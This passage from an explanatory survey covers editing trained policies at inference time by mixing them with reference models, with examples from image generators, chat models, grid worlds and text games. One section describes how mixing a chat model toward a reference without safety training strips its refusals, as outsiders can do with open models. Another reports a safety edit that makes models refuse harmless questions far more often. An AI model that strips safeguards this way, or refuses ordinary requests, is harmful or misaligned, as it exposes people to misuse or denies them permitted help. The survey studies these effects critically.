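An image generator such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture appears. *DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) applies the geometric mixture at each of these steps. Each model's distribution over the next, slightly cleaner image is approximately Gaussian, so the mixture is too, as it was for robot actions. Mixing step by step again only approximates mixing the distributions over finished images.

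They trained the image generator SDXL at six penalties between 500 and 10,000, then used each trained model to approximate the others on 500 prompts. They scored the images automatically with PickScore and HPS v2, which predict which pictures people would prefer, and CLIP, which rates how well a picture matches its prompt. For w between 0 and 1, the average error was below 0.5% of the average score on all three measures.

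That sounds more precise than it is, because the retrained models' scores hardly differ from one another. These are the PickScores for imitations that start from the model trained at β = 2,000, which itself scores 0.2313:

| Penalty imitated | w | Retrained model | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −3 | 0.2273 | 0.2243 |
| 1,000 | −1 | 0.2314 | 0.2296 |
| 5,000 | 0.6 | 0.2311 | 0.2312 |
| 8,000 | 0.75 | 0.2312 | 0.2309 |
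| 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.2308 | 0.2305 |

For the last three rows, guessing 0.2313 every time would have been about as accurate as running the mixture. On HPS v2, the mixture was more accurate than a constant guess. At w = −3, it correctly predicted that a weak penalty lowers quality, but it overstated the drop as 0.0070 instead of 0.0040.

A harder test started from the model trained at β = 500, which had exploited its reward and produced degraded images. Mixing it with the reference model at w = 0.75 recovered much of the detail and style of images from a model trained at β = 2,000. Manujith and colleagues caution that some mixed images look different from the retrained model's even when the two scores are close.

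With Gaussians, a negative w carries the extra risk that the mixture can fail to be a valid distribution. Its inverse variance is (1 − w) divided by the trained model's variance, plus w divided by the reference's. If those variances are 1 and 0.25, then w = −1 gives an inverse variance of 2 − 4 = −2, which is impossible. Equal variances avoid this problem.

Using the mixture to find a good penalty saves a lot of compute. Each SDXL training run took about 336 GPU-hours, and the mixture replaces all but the first, though it requires running two models for every image.

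### How the reference affects safety

If the reference model lacks safety training, moving toward it removes the effects of that training. Liu and colleagues asked Zephyr how to make a fake credit card. The trained model advised strongly against it. At w = 5/6, the mixture produced a statement that it did not condone crime, followed by a general overview of how to make one. The reference gave step-by-step instructions. At w = −9, which moves away from the reference, the model still refused, but its sentences had begun to break down.

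The change can be fairly sudden as w rises. Suppose the trained model opens its reply with a refusal 99% of the time and the reference does so 10% of the time. The mixture refuses 77% of the time at w = 0.5 but only 26% at w = 5/6. A developer who raises w to recover lost maths ability could therefore also lose refusals, and maths and chat benchmarks would not show the loss. Outsiders can deliberately reduce refusals in the same way with many open models, since their developers publish the versions from before and after preference training.

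A safe reference reverses the effect. In *ALIGNBEAM*, Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied five models that often complied with harmful requests. These included medical, financial and mathematical specialists whose extra training had eroded their safety. The researchers mixed in a small safety-trained model at w = 0.5 for the first few tokens of each answer, usually six, then let the original model continue alone. Their method takes an arithmetic mixture of the two models' probabilities, and a small judge model picks the safest of three continuations. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the average refusal rate rose from 38.1% to 91.5%.

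Replacing the safety-trained reference model with a version of the same size that had no such training isolated the reference's effect. On Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered refusals by about 25 percentage points. Removing the judge made almost no difference to refusals of harmful requests.

The opening tokens mattered most. In a test at w = 0.85, mixing three of them raised refusals on AdvBench from 30.4% to 92.7%. Six were too few for the mathematical model, which began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer, so Chawla and colleagues used 20. On a benchmark of longer, disguised requests, refusals rose by only 1.5 points on average, to 21%, and the financial model refused less often than before.

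The original models also took on the reference's excessive caution. Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions rose from 5.6% to 40% on one benchmark and from 11% to 22.3% on another. On the second benchmark, the rate stayed near 20% at every value of w tested, so reducing the edit strength would not have solved the problem.

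## Experiments in grid worlds: readable and fair behaviour

The language-model mixtures strengthened or weakened behaviour that training had already taught, but an owner may also want behaviour that training never rewarded. Two studies tried to add such behaviour in small simulated worlds, mostly grids in which an agent moves one cell at a time. One edit made the agent's aim easier to recognise, and the other made the agent share rewards more evenly among several parties.

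### An observer in the formula

A person who meets a warehouse robot may want to know which of several jobs it is doing. Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy regularization for legible behavior*, call a policy *legible* if an observer can tell it apart from the other policies the agent might be following. Their edit keeps the trained Q-values and adds a term whenever the agent chooses an action:

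edited Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α ln P(true policy | s, a).

P is the probability that a simulated observer assigns to the agent's true policy after seeing the agent take action a in state s. Since P is at most 1, its logarithm is never positive, so the term penalizes ambiguous actions. The penalty weight α corresponds to an edit strength of w = α/(1 + α), so α = 1 gives w = 0.5 and α = 5 gives w = 0.83.

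The simulated observer starts with equal belief in every candidate policy and applies Bayes' rule. P is therefore the probability of the action under the true policy, divided by the sum of its probabilities under all the candidates.

Suppose a robot is going to the loading dock, but an observer thinks it might be going to the charging station. At a junction, it would go straight with probability 0.6 on either errand. It would turn left with probability 0.3 on the way to the dock and 0.05 on the way to the charger. Going straight leaves P, the observer's probability that the robot is going to the dock, at 0.5, while turning left raises it to 0.3/0.35, or 0.86.

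If the Q-values are 7.0 for going straight and 6.8 for turning left, setting α = 1 changes them to 7.0 − 0.69 = 6.31 and 6.8 − 0.15 = 6.65, so the edited robot turns left. With α below about 0.37, it would still go straight.

This edit closely resembles the language-model mixtures with negative w. If the trained policy chooses actions in proportion to e^Q, the edit multiplies each probability by

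[probability under the true policy / average probability under all candidates]^α

and rescales. The agent moves away from whatever the candidate policies have in common, just as those mixtures moved away from the reference model. The same risk follows as with the nonsense tokens, since an action that is rare under the true policy but much rarer under the others counts as highly legible. Only its low Q-value keeps the agent from taking it.

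Persiani and Hellström first tried the edit on an empty 7×7 grid with goals in three of the corners. They trained one policy for each goal, and each policy learned to walk to a wall next to its goal and then follow the wall. That is efficient but can be ambiguous, because a wall may have another goal at its far end. With α = 1, the agent chose a wall that led to only one goal for two of the goals. For the third, it walked through the middle of the grid to keep away from the other two. This fits the geometry, since one of the three corners has another goal at the far end of each of its walls.

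### The tunnel experiment

The larger experiment used a tunnel 200 cells long and 12 wide, containing coloured patches and obstacles. The agent sees 20 cells ahead and can move up, move down or stay level as it travels. It earns 1 point for each cell of its own colour and nothing for other colours. If it hits an obstacle, it loses 10 points and the run ends.

Persiani and Hellström trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the Q-value of every action, on 30,000 random tunnels with a single colour each. They then overlaid four such tunnels that shared the same obstacles. The network could supply a policy for each of the four colours without further training. The observer had to work out which colour the agent was collecting.

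They ran 200 episodes at each penalty weight. Return is the share of the available points that the agent collected:

| Penalty weight α | Edit strength w | Observer's probability for the true policy | Return, own colour | Return, other colours | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
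| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.87 |

The "other colours" column shows the reward the agent would have received if those colours had been rewarded. This fell by about half at α = 1, because the edited agent steered around patches that would have suggested a different goal. This avoidance follows from the penalty, because the purple policy walks over purple cells, and did not have to be programmed.

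The average of 0.51 for the strongest edit understates how well an observer could recognise the agent over several steps, because the observer here judges each step in isolation and then forgets it. With four candidates, an observer who learned nothing would stay at 0.25. If the steps were independent and each carried the average amount of evidence, an observer who remembered them would be about 80% sure of the unedited agent's colour after ten steps, and about 88% sure of the edited agent's (α = 1) after three. The edit makes recognition faster, but an attentive observer could probably recognise the unedited agent too.

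Persiani and Hellström conclude that the agent noticeably loses return or success only at high penalty weights. This is reasonable for return, which stayed at 0.80 at α = 0.1, the smallest weight they tried, and never fell below 0.75. It is harder to accept for collisions, because the share of collision-free runs had already dropped from 0.99 to 0.95 at that weight.

That is about 2 collisions in 200 runs before the edit and 10 in 200 after it. If the true collision rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this wide about 4% of the time, so this is suggestive but not conclusive evidence that the edit increased collisions. Collisions were also more frequent at the next two weights. Across α = 0.1, 0.5 and 1, the agent collided about 28 times in 600 runs, more than four times the unedited rate. At α = 5 it collided about 26 times in 200 runs, far too many to attribute to chance. For a robot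 among people, a few more collisions would matter more than a small loss of return, though they hardly matter in a simulated tunnel.

The size of the penalty can explain the collisions at high weights. When all four policies would make the same move to escape an obstacle, that move leaves the observer assigning each policy a probability of 0.25. The penalty is then α ln 4, which at α = 5 is 6.9 points, close to the 10 points lost in a collision, so a small additional advantage could make the agent choose to collide. At α = 0.1 the penalty is only 0.14 points, which could hardly outweigh a collision directly. A more likely cause at this weight is that small detours put the agent in positions it can't escape, or in ones it rarely met in training, where its Q-values are less reliable.

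A weight α between 0.5 and 1 looks best in this experiment. Raising α from 1 to 5 increased the observer's probability by only 0.03 but increased collisions from about 10 to 26. These numbers may not carry over to another agent, because the effect of α depends on how the observer converts Q-values into probabilities. If the observer assumed that each policy always takes its single best action, no value of α would change the agent's choice, since the true policy's best action would always be at least as informative as any other. The observer must therefore have used graded probabilities, but the paper doesn't give the formula used in this experiment.

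### Whether people read the same signals

The observer in these experiments was a program with access to the same Q-values as the agent, and the study had no human participants. The edit maximises the quantity that the program reports, so a rise in that quantity shows only that the edit works as designed. Persiani and Hellström argue that a person who saw the agent avoid purple cells would also conclude that purple cells are unrewarding. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

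Two later studies put people in the observer's place, although neither edited a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, studied robots that help a person steer toward an object after guessing which object the person wants. Their robot picks the action with the highest value of

closeness to the guessed goal + λ × legibility,

where legibility is the logarithm of how much more likely the action is under the guessed goal than under the most easily confused alternative. This is nearly the same rule, with λ in place of α.

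Twenty people steered a dot toward one of two nearby targets on a screen. Halfway through each trial, the program paused so they could name the target they thought the robot had guessed. Without the legibility term, they were right in 54% of trials, barely above the 50% expected by chance. With λ = 5 (w = 0.83) they were right in 96%, and with λ = 10 (w = 0.91) in 99%.

Adding the legibility term raised participants' average rating of their collaboration with the robot from 4.25 to 7.00 out of 10 at λ = 5. Raising λ to 10 brought no further improvement (6.95), and some participants found the robot too assertive at that setting. In a second study, 15 people reached for boxes with a real robot arm. With λ = 1, they used 27% less joystick input, but each reach took 12% longer because the arm no longer followed the shortest path.

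Liu and colleagues did not test cases where the robot is confident but wrong. They acknowledge that a legible, forceful movement toward the wrong object could then be harder for the user to override.

A legibility edit can also answer a question that nobody is asking. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, had 45 people walk up and down a hallway while a robot came the other way. In some trials the robot's motion emphasised its destination, and in others the side on which it would pass. To measure how early each encounter resolved itself, they recorded how long before the closest approach the two were already on course to pass at a comfortable distance:

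| What the motion emphasised | Time before closest approach (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.28 |
| Destination | 0.08 |
| Passing side, fixed in advance | 1.22 |
| Passing side, adapted to the person (first method) | 1.16 |
| Passing side, adapted to the person (second method) | 1.63 |

Emphasising the destination did no better than emphasising nothing. In a hallway, people can see which end a robot is heading for, but not whether it will pass on the left or the right. Goyal and colleagues then repeated three of the conditions with 45 other people, who listened to a recording and answered questions about it on a phone as they walked. The adaptive methods still resolved encounters earlier, but the distracted walkers didn't rate them any better.

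Persiani and Hellström's formula can handle this, since the candidate policies can be "pass on the left" and "pass on the right" as easily as four colours. But the designer has to choose the candidates, and the simulated observer will not show whether people are wondering about something else.

### Why a fair choice depends on the past

The legibility score depends only on the current state and action, but fairness often can't be scored from these alone. In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) consider agents whose reward is a sum of separate parts, one for each party that benefits. Training maximised the total, but the owner later wants it distributed more evenly.

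The experiments measure fairness with the generalised Gini welfare function, a weighted sum of the parties' returns. The lowest return gets the largest weight, the next lowest a smaller weight, and so on. With two parties and weights of 1 and 0.5, welfare is the smaller return plus half the larger one.

Suppose the warehouse robot has delivered 10 parcels to shop A and 2 to shop B, and can make one more delivery. If it goes to B, the totals are 10 and 3, and welfare is 3 + 5 = 8. If it goes to A, the totals are 11 and 2, and welfare is 2 + 5.5 = 7.5. So B should get the parcel. If the totals were reversed, A should get it, even if the robot's location, load and surroundings were the same.

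A policy that takes only the current state as input has to behave identically in both cases, so it cannot follow the rule "serve whoever is behind". The same is true of any edit whose score depends only on the current state and action.

Such an edit can still be fair on average. A robot that tosses a coin to choose the shop for each of 20 parcels delivers an average of 10 to each shop, without any memory. But in about half of all runs, one shop gets at least 12 parcels. A robot that remembers the totals can deliver exactly 10 to each shop every time.

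Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, distinguish these two aims. An owner can apply the welfare function to the average outcome over many runs, or apply it to each run and then average the results. The first suits a company that processes thousands of jobs a day and cares about its overall figures, while the second suits a patient who will have a treatment only once. For the coin-tossing robot, the welfare of the average outcome is 15, while the average welfare of a run is about 14.1.

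A plan may be unfair even if everyone has received the same total by the end. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways to send 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to the first country for two months and then 20,000 a month to the second. The other sends 10,000 a month to each. Both countries end up with 40,000 doses under either plan, but under the first plan the second country has none for the first two months. The paper therefore defines versions of fairness that apply at every step, at regular intervals or after certain events, as well as at the end.

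### A critic that keeps the totals

Siddique and colleagues give the edit a memory by recording the reward each party has received so far. A list of running totals R accompanies the state, and the reward for each step becomes the change in welfare that the step causes:

step reward = welfare(R + new rewards) − welfare(R).

In the parcel example, a delivery to B gives a reward of 8 − 7 = 1 and a delivery to A gives 7.5 − 7 = 0.5. When the rewards are added up over a run, the intermediate welfare values cancel, as in the proof of the performance difference lemma, leaving the final welfare minus the initial welfare. An objective that depended on the whole history becomes an ordinary sum of rewards, which standard reinforcement-learning methods can handle.

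This sum measures fairness within each run. Siddique and colleagues say that they want to maximise the welfare of the *average* return, and treat this as equivalent to the average welfare of a run, but the coin-tossing robot shows that the two can differ. The difference is fairly harmless, because the welfare of the average return is never lower than the average welfare of a run, so raising the second raises a guaranteed minimum for the first. The cancellation also means that, without discounting, only the final totals affect the score, so the two vaccine plans would score the same.

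A separate neural network, called QFair, learns to predict how much further welfare each action will bring, given the state and the running totals. A network that evaluates actions in this way is called a *critic*. To collect its training data, Siddique and colleagues ran the trained policy with 10% of its moves replaced by random ones, because a policy that nearly always does the same thing produces too little variety for the critic to learn from.

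When the agent acts, the program combines the two networks using the score formula, with λ times the critic's score in the exponent, so w = λ/(1 + λ). The critic took 500,000 steps to train, half as many as the original policy. The critic needs each party's separate reward while the agent is running, so the method can't be used if only their sum is available.

The program rescales the critic's scores in every state to have an average of zero and a variance of one, which keeps the two networks' outputs on comparable scales. But with four possible actions, the best and worst rescaled scores can differ by at most about 2.8, so the edit can push only so hard, even when the choice matters greatly for fairness. The rescaling also enlarges trivial differences, so the edit pushes about as hard when the choice hardly matters. The published lists of settings omit λ, so readers can't calculate how strong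 the push was.

Running totals take almost no storage, but they can grow without limit, and a critic may receive totals that did not occur in its training. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) warns that learning with a perfect memory of past allocations can become computationally infeasible. It proposes giving allocations less weight the older they are, much as ordinary discounting gives less weight to rewards further in the future.

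### Sea otters and abalone

The edit did best in a simulation of two endangered species, sea otters and northern abalone. Sea otters eat abalone, so protecting one species can harm the other. The agent can introduce otters, enforce rules against poaching, control the number of otters, do the last two at half strength each, or do nothing. Its training reward was the sum of the two population densities.

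Siddique and colleagues compared three versions of each agent: the original, the edited one, and one retrained from the start to maximise welfare. They ran the comparison with three standard learning algorithms, using 20 random seeds for each. Two of these, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and advantage actor-critic (A2C), adjust action probabilities directly, while the third, deep Q-network (DQN), learns Q-values.

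The original agents let the dominant species grow and neglected the weaker one. The edited agents had the most even populations of all the versions and the largest population of the worse-off species, and their total reward remained competitive. Their welfare often matched that of the retrained agents and sometimes exceeded it. The edited DQN agent had much more even populations than the retrained one, and higher welfare. Siddique and colleagues present these results in charts without a table, so the sizes of the gains are approximate.

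It is surprising that an edit beats retraining for the same goal, since retraining can in principle reach any policy that an edit can. This is probably because the retrained agents did not reach the best policy for their objective. The experiments therefore compare editing with what these retraining algorithms achieved, which may be some way short of the best possible result.

### The crop that the edit left behind

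The results were very different in a farming task. The agent walks around a 10×10 grid with patches of apples, melons, berries and wheat. Melons are valuable but regrow slowly, wheat is cheap and regrows quickly, and berry yields are random. Each crop counts as one party, and a fair agent should collect some of all four. The figures are averages over five random seeds:

| Algorithm | Total, original | Total, edited | Total, retrained | Worst-off crop, original | Worst-off crop, edited | Worst-off crop, retrained |
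|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700 | 804 | 483 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 52.12 |
| A2C | 600 | 695 | 614 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| DQN | 530 | 639 | 619 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

The original PPO agent earned almost all its reward from one crop. The edit raised its total by 104 points, about 80 of them from the two crops in the middle. The lowest-earning crop still brought in almost nothing. Retraining PPO for fairness raised the reward from that crop to 52 points, with large variation between runs (standard deviation 28), but lowered the total to 483.

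Siddique and colleagues describe the edited agents' solutions as both fair and efficient. These solutions were more efficient than the original agents' and somewhat less unequal. With welfare weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, from the worst-off crop to the best-off, welfare is about 88 for the original PPO agent, 111 to 121 for the edited one and 147 to 163 for the retrained one, depending on how the two middle crops divide their share. By this measure, the edit achieved roughly a third to a half of the improvement that retraining did, but it achieved no improvement by a measure that mainly considers the worst-off crop.

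The loss of total reward isn't always so large. In another task, an agent collected three kinds of resource in a four-room maze. Retraining PPO for fairness raised the worst-off resource to 57 points, compared with 0.22 for the edited agent, and reduced the total by only about 5%, from 296 to 280.

Retraining did not always produce fair behaviour either. The worst-off crop received 0.00 points after retraining with A2C and 0.05 with DQN. Retraining with either algorithm also produced less total reward than the edit did, and treated that crop no more fairly.

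### Whether tiny probabilities explain the failure

The edit can only reweight actions that the trained policy already takes, and it works poorly on very rare ones. Suppose a neglected patch is six moves away, and the trained policy makes each of those moves with probability 0.001. With λ = 2 (w = 0.67), the largest possible difference in the critic's scores multiplies the odds of a move by about 286, which raises its probability to 22%. The chance of making all six moves in a row is then about 1 in 8,000. If the program always takes the most probable action, the agent never starts toward the patch.

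This probably accounts for part of the failure. The original PPO agent earned 0.01 points from its worst-off crop, so it must have gone there very rarely. But the edited agent shifted about 80 points to other crops, so the trained policy's probabilities were large enough to change in at least some states. The DQN result is also hard to explain this way. DQN learns Q-values, and a single step in the wrong direction usually lowers those only a little, since the agent can turn back. The edit should therefore have been able to change the agent's choices, yet the worst-off crop still got only 0.22 points.

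The critic is another possible explanation. Its scores, like the Q-values from training, are based on the assumption that the unedited policy makes all the later choices, here with 10% random moves. A first step toward a distant patch brings no benefit if that policy turns round at the next step, so the critic is unlikely to recommend it, however valuable the whole trip would be. The shielded robot at the closed walkway had the same problem with its detour.

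The training data would make this worse. If the trained policy never makes the six moves itself, they occur only as random moves, each with probability 0.025. A direct trip would then happen about once in 4 billion attempts. The critic trained on only 500,000 steps, so it could hardly have learned that the trip was worthwhile.

The sea otter task avoids both difficulties. Each action is a complete intervention that directly affects the populations, so the agent doesn't have to take several unlikely actions in a row before a neglected party benefits.

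The two explanations call for different remedies. If small probabilities are the cause, a larger λ should help, as should an arithmetic mixture with a policy that visits all the patches. If the critic is the cause, a larger λ would only make the agent follow the wrong scores more closely. Retraining the critic on runs of the edited agent might work better, because the new scores would be based on an agent that continues toward the neglected patch. The agent would first have to reach that patch often enough for the critic to learn from it, but the trained policy could stay frozen throughout. Siddique and colleagues don't report retraining the critic this way or measuring the trained policy's probabilities on the way to the neglected patch, so their results don't settle how much each cause contributed.

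## Text games with labelled harms

Siddique and colleagues could calculate fairness from running totals of reward, but no such totals exist for deception or killing. A program that edits a policy to avoid these harms has to classify each action from a description of it. Researchers often study such edits in text games, where people can label the harmful scenes in advance and then count how many an agent reaches.

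The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, published in 2023, contains 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with 572,322 labelled scenes, according to *BELLS* (2024). The player reads a scene, picks an action from a list and earns points for reaching goals. The labels cover 13 kinds of ethical violation, including deception, killing and stealing. They also cover several kinds of power-seeking, such as gaining money or social influence, and "disutility", which means making other characters worse off. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains that an action's labels come from the scene it leads to, not from the wording of the option.

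*AI Deception* (2023) summarises the original experiments, in which agents trained by reinforcement learning without ethical guardrails were the best at achieving their goals but also behaved the worst. *BELLS* notes that the games aren't meant to show realistic ways an AI system could cause harm. The games are more useful for comparing methods than for estimating danger.

### An artificial conscience

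The main alternative to editing a policy after training is to penalise harm during training. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) developed such a penalty for 25 text adventures by the 1980s game company Infocom. They labelled harms by reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code. Even in walkthroughs by human experts, 17.2% of the actions that earned reward were immoral.

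The "artificial conscience" is a language model that scores how immoral each action is. If the score is above a threshold, the program subtracts 10 from the action's Q-value, which nearly bans the action. This happens while the agent learns, so it can find other ways to earn reward. The penalty reduced average immorality per episode from 3.13 to 1.90 and hardly changed progress through the games (3.68% without it, 3.64% with it). When the true labels replaced the language model, immorality fell to 0.13 and progress to 3.52%.

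Subtracting a penalty proportional to the raw score, with no threshold, worked less well, with immorality of 2.42 and progress of 3.08%. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the weaker result to noise in the scores. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022) also limited a text-game agent to actions that a language model judged acceptable. Its agent behaved harmfully 25% less often than agents using earlier value-alignment methods and performed 4% better at its tasks.

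The creators of MACHIAVELLI trained agents with a similar penalty for immorality, power-seeking and disutility.

### Averaging in a classifier

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, tried to get the same benefit without retraining. They trained a Q-learning agent on each game for 50,000 steps, rewarding only points, then froze it. They also trained a classifier for each kind of harm, using different games from the ones used for testing. Each classifier is a small language model that reads a scene and an action and outputs a logit, which is high if the harm is likely.

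At each choice, the program turns the classifier's logits into probabilities proportional to e^(−logit), so the safest-looking action gets the highest probability. It also turns the agent's Q-values into probabilities proportional to e^Q. It then takes a weighted arithmetic mean of the two distributions, with weight w on the classifier's and 1 − w on the agent's.

Suppose a guard blocks a door, and the agent's Q-values are 3 for attacking, 1 for talking and 0 for leaving. The classifier for killing gives these actions logits of 4, −3 and −3.

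| Action | Trained agent | Classifier | Arithmetic mixture, w = 0.5 | Geometric mixture, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.84 | 0.0005 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Talk | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Leave | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.36 |

Attacking is still the edited agent's most likely choice, even though the classifier rates it as almost certainly the worst option. As at the warehouse walkway, a harmful action keeps at least half its trained probability at w = 0.5. Even a perfect classifier can't lower that minimum, because its share of the mixture can only add probability.

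This limit applies to each choice separately. Totals over a whole game can fall by more than half, because different choices also lead the agent to different scenes.

The arithmetic mixture also affects scenes where nothing is harmful, because it takes half its decisions from a classifier that doesn't account for winning the game. If all three logits were −3, the classifier would give each action a probability of one third, and the probability of the agent's most likely action would fall from 0.84 to 0.59. If a goal required ten such choices in a row, the chance of making them all would fall from about 18% to 0.5%. The score formula would leave the probabilities unchanged in such a scene because the scores are equal. So would the artificial conscience, which changes only the actions it flags.

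### Points against violations

Mujtaba and colleagues tested the edit on ten of the benchmark's 30 test games, chosen because they contain many kinds of harm. They ran each agent ten times per game. Points are given as a percentage of those available, and harms are scaled so that an agent choosing at random scores 100. The last column shows violations divided by points, much as Hendrycks and colleagues divided immorality by progress.

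| Agent | Points | All violations | Power-seeking | Violations per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 29.7 | 162 | 164 | 5.5 |
| Edited, w = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 | 103 | 5.5 |
| Edited, w = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 | 6.4 |
| Edited, w = 0.8 | 13.0 | 96 | 90 | 7.4 |
| Edited, w = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 | 8.0 |
| Trained with harm penalty | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 3.8 |
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 8.3 |
| Choosing by true labels | 13.1 | 82 | 89 | 6.3 |

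Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their edit leads to more ethical behaviour than training with the penalty. If we ignore points, this is true of total violations, which fall to 95 for the edited agent at w = 1, compared with 106 for the penalty-trained agent. But compared with random play, the edited agent at w = 1 earns no more points and commits only 5% fewer violations.

The clearest comparison is at w = 0.2, where the edited agent had about as many violations as the penalty-trained one. The edited agent earned 19.2 points and the penalty-trained agent 27.7, so training with the penalty kept more than twice as much of the advantage over random play. Penalty training lowered the score by only 2 points from the original 29.7. The edited agent never had fewer violations per point than the unedited agent. This ratio matters less to an owner who wants few violations regardless of score,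 but that owner could also prevent violations by not running the agent.

The edit did little to reduce violations by an agent already trained with the penalty. At w = 0.2, it lowered the agent's violations from 106 to 104 and its points from 27.7 to 18.3.

Each edited agent in the experiment targeted a single harm, and the table averages over these agents. The results are better for the harm each agent targeted. At w = 1, the agent that targeted killing scored 50 for killing, and the one that targeted deception scored 65 for deception. A single penalty-trained agent scored 102 for killing and 98 for deception. An owner who cares about one harm and can accept very low return may therefore prefer the edit.

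The comparison doesn't show that the timing of the intervention caused the difference, because the two methods also use different formulas. One subtracts a penalty from the Q-values of flagged actions, and the other averages in a second policy at every choice. Subtracting the same penalty from the frozen agent's Q-values would have isolated the effect of timing, but Mujtaba and colleagues do not report trying it. They also compared the edit with agents based on the language model Llama 2 7B, which earned only 12 to 13 points even without the ethical prompt. That model dates from 2023, so the comparison provides little evidence about current models.

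### How much the classifiers contributed

Mujtaba and colleagues also ran the edit on the points-trained agent with the classifiers reversed, so that they favoured harmful actions. This serves as a useful control:

| | Unedited | w = 0.2, away from harm | w = 0.2, toward harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 29.7 | 19.2 | 19.3 |
| All violations | 162 | 106 | 108 |
| Deception | 142 | 92 | 111 |
| Killing | 162 | 104 | 117 |
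| Intending harm | 172 | 98 | 122 |

Steering toward harm lowered total violations almost as much as steering away from it, and it lowered all ten types of violation the study tracked. Most of the fall in the total at w = 0.2 therefore can't come from the classifiers' predictions. However, the classifiers affected the harms they targeted, and the effect grew with w. At w = 0.8, deception was 71 when the edit steered away from it and 159 when it steered toward it.

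Mixing in a second policy must itself have reduced violations, whichever way that policy steered. The unedited agents may have repeated harmful scenes in a few games, and occasional choices from the second policy may have interrupted these loops. The researchers mention that loops between scenes can lengthen a playthrough. The unedited agents' scores also varied greatly between games. Their trespassing score averaged 197 with a standard deviation of 325, so a few games must have contributed much of the average.

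Mujtaba and colleagues don't say how the unedited agent chose its actions. If it always took its best action while the edited agent sampled actions at random, some of the lost points would also come from sampling. Setting w to 0 in the program that samples from the Q-values would test this.

With such large variation and only ten games, the reductions in stealing, spying and trespassing were not statistically significant, although those for most other harms were. The study gives different figures for physical harm in two tables (85 and 104 at w = 0.5), so that result is uncertain.

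### Rare harms and questionable labels

The classifiers had an average accuracy of 88.8%, but accuracy can be misleading when harms are rare. Killing had about 100 positive examples and nearly 20,000 negative ones, so a program that always answered "no killing" would be right about 99% of the time. The researchers trained each classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples to make it catch more of the rare cases. This gave an average *recall* (the share of harmful actions that a classifier flags) of 89.6%, but also many false alarms.

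*Precision* is the share of flagged actions that are really harmful. The researchers report recall and F1, a score that combines precision and recall, and these two numbers determine the precision shown here:

| Harm | Accuracy (%) | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Violations at w = 1 | Violations with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 91 | 85 | 29 | 65 | 34 |
| Killing | 93 | 94 | 11 | 50 | 30 |
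| Stealing | 92 | 98 | 6 | 71 | 43 |
| Unfairness | 67 | 67 | 1 | 90 | 23 |

The classifier for unfairness was the worst, and the edit reduced unfairness by only 10% compared with random play. An agent that chose by the true labels reduced it by 77%, so the game did offer fairer options. For killing, a precision of 11% weakened the edit much less. The edit only compares the actions available in one scene, so a false alarm that raises every action's logit equally has no effect. How well a classifier ranks the actions within a scene matters more than its precision, but the study doesn't report how accurate that ranking is.

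Mujtaba and colleagues consider false alarms fairly harmless because they make an agent more cautious. But a false alarm on one action moves probability to the others, which can lower the agent's score if the flagged action was the right one.

The labels also limit what a classifier can achieve. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which used MACHIAVELLI to test an automatic detector of misbehaviour, found a scene where taking an afternoon nap was labelled as more power-seeking than pretending to be a rich guest. The detector strongly favoured the opposite answer. An action's labels come from the next scene, so the nap may have led to something its wording doesn't suggest. Even an edit that followed such labels perfectly would sometimes make the policy avoid the wrong action.

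### Less killing, more deception

Reducing one harm often changes others. Mujtaba and colleagues measured correlations between harms across agents that targeted different harms. Killing, physical harm, non-physical harm and power-seeking tended to rise and fall together. Some of this correlation follows from the definitions, because every killing also counts as physical harm.

Killing and physical harm were negatively correlated with deception and spying, probably because many scenes offer a milder wrong as the alternative to a violent one. If the player can get past a guard only by attacking or lying, an edit that discourages killing makes lying more likely. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad the owner considers each harm, but the total counts each as one violation.

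Some scenes also have no harmless action, and some goals require a violation. This helps explain why even the agents that used true labels to choose actions, each avoiding one type of harm, still committed 82% as many violations in total as agents that played randomly.

An edit can target several harms by averaging the probabilities from their classifiers. Mujtaba and colleagues tested pairs of harms chosen from deception, physical harm and non-physical harm. At w = 0.5, agents edited to avoid both harms in a pair had 97 violations on average and earned 14.1 points, compared with 100 and 15.6 for those edited to avoid one. Averaging halves the influence each classifier would have alone. A classifier that rates an action as harmless can therefore outweigh one that rates it as very harmful, just as the trained agent can outweigh a single classifier.

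The same edit can also make an agent trained to avoid harm cause more of it, so training with a penalty doesn't protect against someone who controls how the agent's actions are chosen.

### Defending a computer network

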